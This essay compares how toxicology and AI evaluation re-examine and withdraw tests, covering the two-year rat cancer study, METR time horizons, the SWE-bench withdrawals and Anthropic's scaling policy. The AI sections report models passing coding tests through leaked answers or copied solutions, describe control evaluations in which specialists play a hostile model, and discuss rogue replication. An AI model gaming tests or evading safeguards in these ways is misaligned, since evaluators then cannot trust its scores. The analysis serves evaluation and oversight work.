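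A company that takes precautions early should also decide which results would lead it to drop them. Otherwise a precaution adopted because of uncertainty can stay in place after the uncertainty is resolved and keep obstructing scientists. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes a test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. The project represented several weeks of work on three harmless organisms. In the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI adds that it does not yet have a threshold for what would be concerning. Until it sets one, no score on that test, high or low, commits it to changing its safeguards.

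## How toxicology re-examines and withdraws its tests

Toxicologists have formal procedures for adding tests to the official list and removing them, but no routine procedure for checking whether a listed test should stay on it. They usually re-examine a test because somebody wants to stop using it. In three recent cases, drug regulators made the two-year rat cancer test conditional, and European authorities abolished two animal tests that manufacturers ran on batches of medicine.

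### How a new test gets onto the list

Public validation bodies check new tests before regulators accept them. The main ones are the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM) and, in the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM). An alternative method replaces laboratory animals, uses fewer of them or causes them less distress.

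The shared rules are in Guidance Document 34, which the OECD (2005) published after seven years of work. A new test needs a stated purpose, a public protocol and an explained link between what it measures and the harm of interest. Its results must repeat within and between laboratories, which should try it on reference chemicals, preferably under code. Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, sets out the usual steps:

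1. The test's developer refines it until the results look promising, then writes a standard procedure.
2. In prevalidation, the developer and other laboratories try the procedure on a small scale, and independent reviewers examine the results.
3. Several laboratories run a full trial to measure how well the results repeat and how well they match the harm of interest.
4. The organisers settle the final protocol, and a second independent review leads to a recommendation for or against using the test in regulation.
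5. The OECD turns the protocol into a test guideline.

A validation study costs $300,000 to $500,000 on average and can fail late. ICCVAM's study of a test that used human breast cancer cells to detect oestrogen-like chemicals ran from 2004 to 2011 and cost more than $4 million. The organisers stopped it because laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. Harrill traces the failure to a seemingly minor difference in procedure.

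The OECD began revising Guidance Document 34 in 2023, partly to avoid such waste. It expects to finish in 2027, according to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, from ESTIV, a European society for non-animal toxicology. The main addition is a set of readiness criteria for people to apply before they pay for a large trial. Harrill, who co-leads the revision, presented the draft criteria in September 2025. They cover whether the test answers a question regulators have, whether its developer knows the main sources of variation, and whether the developer's own laboratory can repeat the results over time.

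### The exemption for established tests

The changes that ESTIV and Harrill describe all concern how new or updated tests are accepted. Guidance Document 34 acknowledges that regulators accept many long-used tests "without the prerequisite for formal validation" by present-day criteria, and that the OECD's guidelines are largely based on such tests. This admission is much stronger evidence of adoption by precedent than the conference poster Karmaus and colleagues cited.

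The exemption exists in practice rather than on paper, since the same document applies its principles to all new, revised and historical tests. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* likewise says that validation and trials across laboratories matter for animal tests as well as for newer ones. But only a replacement must be shown "unambiguously" to perform at least as well as the old test.

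There are practical reasons to spare established tests, since toxicologists have decades of experience with them and rechecking them all would be expensive. The OECD has more than 160 test guidelines. At the average cost of a validation study, checking them all would cost $48 million to $80 million, and long animal studies would probably cost more than average. It would be cheaper to start with the tests that the most decisions depend on, but nobody has an obvious reason to pay for this. The developer of a new test wants regulators to accept it, whereas a company that already has acceptable results from an old test gains little by questioning them.

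Guidance Document 34 recommends periodic review for one group of tests, those that give repeatable results but whose link to the harm is only partly established. Its examples include guidelines for detecting nerve damage and harm to unborn animals. The recommendation doesn't specify how often the reviews should happen or who should do them. In 2008, the OECD published a retrospective assessment of its guideline on damage to the developing nervous system. Fifteen years later, the National Academies still listed such damage among the harms that animal tests cover inadequately. They also found very few high-quality reviews comparing animal results with effects in people, and recommended that US agencies and the OECD convene experts to review and update the animal tests.

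### Who can ask for a deletion

Almost anyone with an interest in a test can start the process of deleting it. Under OECD (2009) procedures, OECD staff or the European Commission can propose a deletion directly, while member countries, industry groups and animal-welfare groups can propose one through a national co-ordinator. The OECD's *Standard Project Submission Form* includes a checkbox for deletions. The co-ordinators, who represent regulatory authorities, meet once a year. If they approve a proposal, it goes through two more committees and then to the OECD's governing Council.

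The conditions for deleting a test are harder to meet. The proposer has to show that the deletion would not interfere with "existing or foreseen regulatory needs" and would be compatible with mutual acceptance of data. The OECD gives two reasons why a test might no longer be needed: regulators need different data, or a better technique exists. Poor prediction is not one of them, although a proposer with no replacement to offer may put forward any "valid argument".

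If a law requires a test's result, evidence that the result is misleading may not be enough to remove the test. Legal requirements of this kind kept the LD50 guideline in force for a decade after the first alternative arrived. Keeping a test because a law requires it is sensible where the test still provides some protection, but it can also keep a test in use that gives false reassurance.

### The two-year rat test on trial

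The most careful re-examination of an established test concerned the two-year rat cancer test for medicines. Under a 1997 guideline, a drug that people would take for six months or longer normally needed this test and one in mice. The guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical rules.

Companies suspected that they could often predict the rat result from evidence they already had. An analysis based mainly on 182 drugs from 13 companies looked for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, hormonal effects, and positive results in tests for genetic damage. When none of the three was present, the two-year rat study was tumour-free 82% of the time. But the analysis was retrospective, so it couldn't show whether companies and regulators would agree about a drug before they had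 the rat result.

The ICH started revising the guideline in 2012 and organised a prospective study to find out. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes how each company wrote a file predicting the outcome of a rat study that was still running or had not yet begun. The company also had to state whether the rat study would add to what was known about the risk to people. Regulators from the European Union, the United States and Japan reviewed the files separately, without knowing the company or the drug, and Canadian and Swiss regulators joined them later. When a rat study ended, the regulators judged its result without seeing the matching file before comparing the two.

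The organisers tried to keep study results from influencing the predictions. At first a company could submit its file up to 18 months into its rat study, but in 2016 they shortened this to 14 months. They also excluded one file because it contained interim results. Companies had submitted 49 files by the end of 2017, and 45 remained after that exclusion and the removal of three more for which the companies could not supply the final rat report.

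| Regulators' category before the result | Files | Tumours in rats | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain, so a rat study is useful | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Likely to cause tumours in rats but not people | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Unlikely to cause tumours in either | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The last two categories contain the 24 drugs for which at least one regulator agreed with the company that the rat study would add nothing. For 12 of these drugs, all the regulators agreed, so the companies could have skipped 12 of the 45 rat studies, or 27%.

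The 95% confidence interval for that 27% share runs from about 15% to 42%. The share may be too high for drugs in general, because companies chose which files to submit and the organisers particularly wanted files arguing against a rat study. It may also be too low, because regulators turned down some files for missing information that a company could supply outside the study.

The predictions were only moderately accurate. Of the 12 drugs that regulators considered unlikely to cause tumours in rats or people, nine (75%) caused none in rats. But 15 of the other 33 drugs (45%) also caused none, and with so few drugs the difference could be due to chance. Predictions that tumours would appear were less accurate. Only four of the 12 drugs in the third category clearly caused them, and some of the tumours were not the expected kind.

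### The tumour that the file missed

One of the files predicting no tumours was for a heart drug. In the two-year study, rats developed uterine cancer at about twice the exposure expected in patients. A six-month study had already found enlarged uteruses at the same doses, but neither the company nor the regulators recognised this as a warning. Bourcier and colleagues record no regulator dissenting on this file, so it appears to be one of the 12 cases in which everyone considered the rat study unnecessary.

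One serious surprise in 12 is a rate of about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 38%. The company would need further studies to find out whether the drug would cause cancer in women. The revised guideline treats a change in the weight of reproductive organs as a possible sign of risk. This correction is sensible, but the regulators based it on the same 45 files, so the study can't show how well the improved criteria work on new drugs.

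The study also couldn't establish whether the files or the rats were better at predicting cancer in people. Another file concerned an arthritis drug that suppresses the immune system. Patients taking similar drugs had developed cancer, but the rat study found no tumours, and the regulators considered rodent studies poor at detecting this kind of risk. In a third case, rats unexpectedly developed leukaemia and thyroid tumours, but at exposures 66 and 72 times those of patients, so the regulators still considered the drug unlikely to harm people. That was reasonable, but it means that the people who predicted the rat study would add nothing also helped judge whether it had.

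Independent readers were important even for the rat results. Regulators called eight of the 45 results unclear, seven of which the companies had reported as negative. Regulators were also more cautious than the companies about the files, and in seven cases they unanimously rejected a company's claim that the rat study was unnecessary. Four of those seven drugs caused no tumours, two did, and one result was unclear.

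### From the study to the rule

The ICH changed its guideline in August 2022, ten years after it began. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because each rat study takes two years. Bassan, Steigerwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence*, describe how the new rule works. A company assembles six kinds of evidence:

- the biology of the drug's target
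- the drug's effects on other targets
- tissue changes in longer animal studies
- hormonal effects
- genetic damage
- effects on the immune system

If this evidence indicates that the drug is likely to cause cancer in people, or unlikely to, a rat study would add nothing. When cancer is likely, the drug's label can state the risk. If the evidence leaves the question open, the company runs the rat study.

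Industry members of the ICH group welcomed the change. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, 2024) calls it a landmark that replaces a "check the box" exercise with scientific judgement. Each rat study uses 500 to 700 animals, so skipping the 12 would have saved 6,000 to 8,400 rats. Vahle and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also benefits companies by sparing them ambiguous results and tumour findings that later prove irrelevant to people. The regulators' agreement matters because a company could also avoid a finding that is relevant.

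Vahle and colleagues expected both companies and regulators to be cautious at first. The rule lets companies skip the rat study if regulators agree, but running it is still easier for many of them because they don't have to consult anyone. The rat study is also usually the last animal study before a company applies for approval. If regulators reject the file late, the company has to start a two-year study then, so running it anyway may look safer.

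The same design would suit other expensive tests whose results people think they can predict from cheaper evidence, including uplift trials of AI models. Its main strength is that companies and regulators committed to predictions before anyone knew the results.

### Two tests that Europe abolished

Manufacturers used the abnormal toxicity test to check batches of vaccines and other medicines for unexpected contamination. A laboratory injected a sample into a few mice or guinea pigs and watched to see whether any fell ill or died. *Deletion of test for abnormal toxicity from European Pharmacopoeia*, a paper from the European drug industry federation EFPIA, argued that the test used many animals without demonstrating that a product was safe. The US Food and Drug Administration had already dropped its version of the test.

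The industry would save money if the test disappeared, but regulators came to the same conclusion. After scientific conferences in 2015, the European Pharmacopoeia Commission, which sets Europe's official quality standards for medicines, proposed removing the test from 49 of those standards, as its *Test for Abnormal Toxicity* (2017) explains. It approved the complete removal in November 2017, according to *Suppression Test Abnormal Toxicity Ph.Eur* (2017) from EDQM, the European agency that publishes the standards. A summary of changes from the Danish Medicines Agency describes the test as "neither specific, reproducible, reliable nor suitable for the intended purpose", which means it could fail a good batch or pass a bad one.

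References to the test outlasted the requirement to run it. EFPIA notes that European standards had already stopped requiring it for vaccines. Yet EDQM's *Major 3Rs achievement for Official Control Authority Batch Release of human vaccines* (2018) records that 21 guidelines for the official release of vaccine batches still mentioned it until revised versions took effect on January 1, 2019. In 2018 the World Health Organization's (WHO) expert committee recommended leaving the test out of future documents and disregarding it in those already published, which was quicker than rewriting each one first.

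The rabbit pyrogen test took more work to remove because regulators still needed a way to check for pyrogens, contaminants that cause fever. Laboratories injected a sample into rabbits and took the animals' temperature. The replacement, the monocyte activation test, exposes human blood cells to the sample. By 2016 the European standards listed it as a possible substitute, according to GMP Compliance's *EDQM announces revision of general chapter Monocyte Activation Test (2.6.30)*.

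In June 2021 the European Pharmacopoeia Commission promised to replace the rabbit test in 59 texts within about five years. European Pharmaceutical Review's *European Pharmacopoeia makes milestone pyrogen testing commitment* reports that the Commission published drafts for comment in February 2023 and adopted 57 revised texts in June 2024. The European standards stopped including the rabbit test on January 1, 2026. EDQM's *A major step towards animal-free testing for the test for bacterial endotoxins* presents the change as ending decades of reliance on animals, not as a response to evidence that the test had missed dangerous batches.

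| Test | Early challenge | Decision | End of use or change in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxicity | 2015 conferences, or earlier | November 2017 (Europe), 2018 (WHO) | January 2019 for European vaccine batches |
| Rabbit pyrogen | Substitute named by 2016 | June 2021 commitment, June 2024 adoption | January 2026 in Europe |
| Two-year rat cancer test for drugs | 1990, criticism of high doses | August 2022 | Still in use where the risk is uncertain |

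The January 2026 edition also dropped a guinea-pig test for histamine and a cat test for substances that lower blood pressure. Citeline's *EU Pharmacopoeia Meets New Milestone* reports that their removal leaves no general animal safety tests in the European standards. A manufacturer that exports may still have to run one if another country requires it, so a change in WHO's advice can matter more than a change in one region's rules. NC3Rs (2023) reviewed all of WHO's active guidance on vaccines and biological medicines to find every animal test in it. In October 2025, WHO's expert committee recommended adopting WHO's *Guidelines on the replacement or removal of animal tests* (2025), which cover quality control of these products in general.

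### Four responses to a bad finding

Regulators who learn that a test is worse than they thought can do more than keep it or delete it.

| Response | Example | What drove the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test but claim less for it | Ames test | Evidence of lower accuracy, and no better quick test |
| Require it only when other evidence leaves doubt | Two-year rat cancer test for drugs | Evidence that companies could skip some studies, and savings in animals and time |
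| Replace it | Rabbit pyrogen test | Animal welfare and a ready substitute |
| Delete it without a replacement | Abnormal toxicity test | Evidence that it was unreliable and unnecessary, and animal welfare |

Evidence that a test performs poorly has rarely been enough by itself to get it withdrawn. The Draize eye test stayed in use despite its poor repeatability because no other method fully replaced it. The rabbit pyrogen test was withdrawn without any claim in the official announcements that it predicted badly. Withdrawal usually depended on whether regulators could still make their decisions without the test. They could do without the abnormal toxicity test, so it could be deleted without a substitute. Where a law names a test's result, as with the LD50, someone has to change the law or find another way to supply the number before the test can be withdrawn.

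Each response also has its own risk. A narrower claim protects people only if they know about it. A conditional rule depends on experts recognising the warning signs, which they failed to do with the heart drug. A replacement can repeat the old test's mistakes if scientists choose it for matching the old results. Deleting a test means losing whatever it might have caught by luck, such as a contaminant nobody thought to look for. That risk is a weak reason to keep a test that can't distinguish contamination from chance, but a stronger reason to keep the two-year rat test, which can reveal unexpected kinds of cancer.

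### New policies in Europe and the United States

In June 2026 the European Commission published a roadmap for phasing out animal tests of chemicals, after a petition by EU citizens. *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* (Čavoški, Holden and Lee, 2026) reports that EU regulatory tests used more than 15 million animals between 2015 and 2023, almost 40% of them to assess chemicals. The roadmap would replace animal tests as long as the new methods protect people equally well.

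Regulators could judge whether protection is equal in two ways. They could compare a new method with the animal test, but that would repeat the old problem of treating a doubtful test as the standard. Or they could define an acceptable level of risk and estimate whether the new method keeps people below it. Čavoški and colleagues consider the second approach better in principle. But most chemical assessments today don't estimate how likely or how severe the harm would be, so regulators would first have to agree on a new kind of calculation.

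Čavoški and colleagues see habit and unfamiliarity as bigger obstacles than the law. EU chemicals law already makes tests on vertebrates a last resort, and they conclude that most of the relevant laws leave room for other evidence, but some regulators don't know the new methods well enough to trust them. The roadmap therefore proposes training and "safe spaces" where companies can show regulators new data and discuss them. Companies will want some assurance that these data won't immediately count against a product they have already registered.

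US policy also relies more on giving companies options than on banning tests. Bassan and colleagues point to the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which lets drug companies use alternatives to animal tests to show that a drug is safe and effective. The National Institutes of Health's Complement-ARIE programme includes a validation network for new methods, and Harrill reported in 2025 that the people revising Guidance Document 34 were sharing their readiness criteria with the network.

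The OECD continues to add tests. Its latest additions include a guideline using human liver cells and two more laboratory methods for detecting skin allergies, according to ICAPO (2026), an animal-protection coalition. But adding a test doesn't remove an old one, and the European roadmap sets no firm dates for removing animal tests. Čavoški and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited time left in the current Commission's term. A deadline worked for the rabbit pyrogen test, which disappeared within five years of the commitment to end it, but a substitute already existed. A fixed date could leave regulators without usable evidence on harms that no accepted substitute can detect. A better rule would start the phase-out period for each animal test when its replacement passes validation.

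## How AI capability tests are re-examined and withdrawn

Drug regulators could spend ten years revising their rule on rat cancer tests without making the old studies useless, because a chemical stays the same. AI evaluators have much less time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that the length of software task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is 3.3 doublings a year, so a body that reviewed its tests annually would find models completing tasks about ten times as long as at the previous review.

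### Why evidence about AI models ages

A capability score describes one model running with one set of tools, and developers replace both. Better tools can make a score obsolete even if the model stays the same, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score.

A test can also lose its value without being changed. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes the tasks and their solutions, a model may pass by remembering the answers. The Ames test for chemicals does not have this problem.

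Tests can saturate even if nothing leaks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a task's power to tell models apart as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the task's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far the answer has leaked or developers have tuned their models to the test. The function φ is highest where difficulty matches ability, because a task that every model passes, or every model fails, can't tell them apart. As c rises, the easiest tasks in a fixed set stop being informative first. Esposito and Zhang also conclude that replacement tasks get more expensive at an increasing rate, because fewer and fewer experts can write them. They assume this rather than demonstrate it, though it fits METR's experience.

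Choosing a recent test gives little protection against saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart. The share was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that OpenAI has used in its safety testing, came out in July 2024. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September an OpenAI model scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions. Human experts with internet access scored about 79%.

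When AI evaluators find a fault in a task, they can fix it and rerun the test on many models in days, whereas toxicologists need another two years to repeat a rat cancer study. But evaluators can only do this while the old models are available. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Evaluators cannot check a retired model's old scores unless the developer keeps a copy of the model for them.

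### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and finds the human time at which a fitted curve of the model's success rate crosses 50%. Many people rely on METR's graph of these horizons to forecast AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

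METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the first major revision, ten months after the original. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It removed or changed tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or models could easily get the points without doing the work. METR also switched to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

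METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software to separate the effects of the two changes. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These differences were small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, and METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the new tasks and from chance. Toxicologists could rarely afford to revalidate a test this carefully.

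The new tasks lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. One version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The trend therefore became steeper, although METR had measured mostly the same models:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
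| Revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 report | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR considers the revised set better and attributes the steeper trend to a slightly different mix of difficulty. It acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. The growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks METR had available, and anyone planning reviews should allow for a fivefold to tenfold or greater increase in a year. The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing.

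#### What the human times are worth

The evidence on how long tasks take people is weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The revision raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on six of the tasks in the original set, but on only five in the revised set, and it estimated the times for the other 26.

METR times professionals who have about five years' relevant experience on average but are new to each project. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less time. A model with a two-hour horizon fails half the time on METR's two-hour tasks, and most real jobs are less clearly specified than those tasks, so an employer can't hand it just any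 two-hour job.

An outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much the human completion times affect METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time too.

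The graph is therefore better for estimating how fast models are improving than for deciding whether one has crossed a fixed threshold. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If that figure were off by a factor of up to 2.3, the true value could be from 12 to 62 hours.

#### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the revised tasks were already too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6's success rate drops to half on tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the exact figure literally. The model had passed more than 80% of the tasks, so METR had few failures on which to base the estimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, the ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart.

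A few months later, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites press coverage. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

Longer tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR employee, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. If models keep improving tenfold a year, the tasks would need to be ten times as long a year later, and timing them would take 32,000 hours. At that rate, a test that stays ahead of models for two years from November 2026 would need tasks about 100 times as long as the 27 hours that models can already manage. Each task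 would take a person well over a year of full-time work.

METR nevertheless extended the set in its November 2026 update, adding much longer tasks and some whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but progress there may not carry over to tasks that require judgement.

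These open-ended tasks leave plenty of room for models to improve, but they are harder to use as a standard. METR's staff had to grade the evaluations themselves, and another team might have graded them differently. A regulator that relied on such a test would need to know how well independent graders agree.

The November figures also make one of METR's own safety arguments out of date. In late 2025 METR judged rogue replication by one OpenAI model very unlikely, partly because it expected the company's models to stay below a 20-hour time horizon until April 2026. Public models have since reached 27 hours. Evaluators can therefore no longer use the 20-hour argument to show that these models couldn't survive on the internet by themselves, although the longer horizon doesn't show that they could.

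### Two coding tests withdrawn in five months

The best-documented withdrawal of an AI test concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI used it to track software skills under its safety framework, though it doesn't directly test for a dangerous capability. Each task gives the model a bug report from a public software project and asks for a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies automatic checks that the model can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

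OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow improvement. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the hidden checks required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another, the checks covered three bugs, although the instructions described only one.

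That is 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the set. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 81%, so the test was almost saturated, but nobody could have known that from the score alone.

OpenAI also found that answers had leaked. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The instructions for one task left out a setting that the checks required, but the model had learned about it from the software's release notes and mentioned it in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some of them. Because faulty checks lower scores and leaked answers raise them, a score on this test gave neither an upper nor a lower limit on a model's ability.

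OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro from the company Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation four and a half months later, on July 8. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

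The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model must pass at least a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change records.

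OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for leaked answers before recommending it, but audited the tasks only afterwards. Toxicologists would have called for validation first, and they would also have had somewhere to send a complaint. In the discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider who audited the whole benchmark says that 15 to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable and that the maintainers never replied to a message about the problem.

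Still, OpenAI published detailed evidence against two tests on which its models scored well, within two years of the first test's release. It also found that AI agents make such audits cheaper, which should help evaluators keep up. Other organisations don't have to follow its decision, though. The research organisation Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified, labelled "Flawed" (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Keeping the old results with a warning is reasonable, because researchers can still use them to study past progress.

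### What developers use when a test is saturated

A low score on a dangerous-capability test makes it easy to argue that a model is safe, on the grounds that a model that can't do a task can't help anyone else do it. Around the start of 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris told Transformer that such arguments would fail within a year. Anthropic conceded about as much for biology in February 2026, writing that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low (Anthropic 2026). But passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and added that the large laboratory trial it had supported didn't resolve it, partly because newer models were available by the time the trial ended.

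According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to conclude that earlier models couldn't replace an AI researcher. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only colleague, and they said it couldn't.

A survey like this is useful because the respondents had used the model for the work in question and could notice weaknesses that no test covers. But 16 employees are a small group with a financial interest in the company's success, and outsiders can't repeat the survey on the next model. The survey would have been more convincing if the company had stated beforehand how many positive answers would change its decision and had included some respondents from outside the company.

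Evaluators can also give models problems that nobody has solved. Developers can't have trained a model on the answers, and there is no human score to reach. Each problem can be used only once, because its solution may enter later training data, but several models can attempt the same batch at the same time. This method suits mathematics much better than biological weapons, where evaluators don't want a model to solve the problem.

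Another approach is to accept that the model may be dangerous and test the safeguards. In a control evaluation, evaluators assume that a model is trying to get around its developer's precautions and test whether it would succeed. Specialists, often with help from AI, play the hostile model and look for gaps. A safeguard test can saturate too, if attackers improve and the specialists don't.

### Anthropic's move from tests to judgement

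Anthropic's safety policy shows how far one company has moved from tests to judgement since 2023:

| Version | How the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tests specified in advance | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
| October 2024 | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from the threshold | The same |
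| February 2026 | A reasoned assessment of risk, which the company publishes | Safeguards the company commits to alone, plus recommendations for the whole industry |

The most important change to testing came in 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or raise an alarm well before the real threshold. The best tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the company's board to approve them beforehand. For example, a board that had approved SWE-Bench Pro in March would have been relying on a discredited test by July.

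The 2026 version changed what happens after the tests, and Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low. It gave three reasons for the change: the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a company would find the requirements at the higher levels very hard to meet alone. Anthropic kept its existing protections. It now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research, but none for autonomous replication.

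Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of preset tests. The report describes what its models can do, who might misuse them, which safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. At the November rate of progress, models' time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. Anthropic also promises to publish an update if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

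#### Does judgement bind a company less?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The main objection is that they can reach whatever conclusion suits the company, whereas everyone can see a failed test. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a company "grading its own homework", because Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact.

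The February revision lends the objection some support. It removed the threshold about entry-level researchers, which Anthropic had just surveyed its staff about, and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can raise it as its models approach it.

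However, a test written into the same policy would not have bound Anthropic much more firmly. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the company never really committed to a pause, because it could rewrite the policy at any time. The older versions also contained an exception for cases where competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. A fixed test can also bind a company to the wrong thing. If Anthropic had promised to add safeguards only when a model reached some score on a saturated test, it would have had to treat every new model alike.

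Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had an incentive under the old policy not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive, but it also makes an admission less consequential, since the company can now report that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund were initially critical but became more positive, mainly because they think the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent.

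The objection is strongest where nobody outside the company can check the judgement. The February policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has heavily redacted it. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must receive a nearly complete version of the report, and they publish their opinion, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8. It says version 3.2 lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request an outside review.

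METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, shows how much such a review can achieve. Readers learn what a competent outsider concluded, but they can't repeat the reasoning. METR studied how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports its conclusion that the speed-up might be a factor of two. That is close to the wording of Anthropic's threshold, although the two figures may not use the same baseline. According to the assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

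### Who has to re-examine a test

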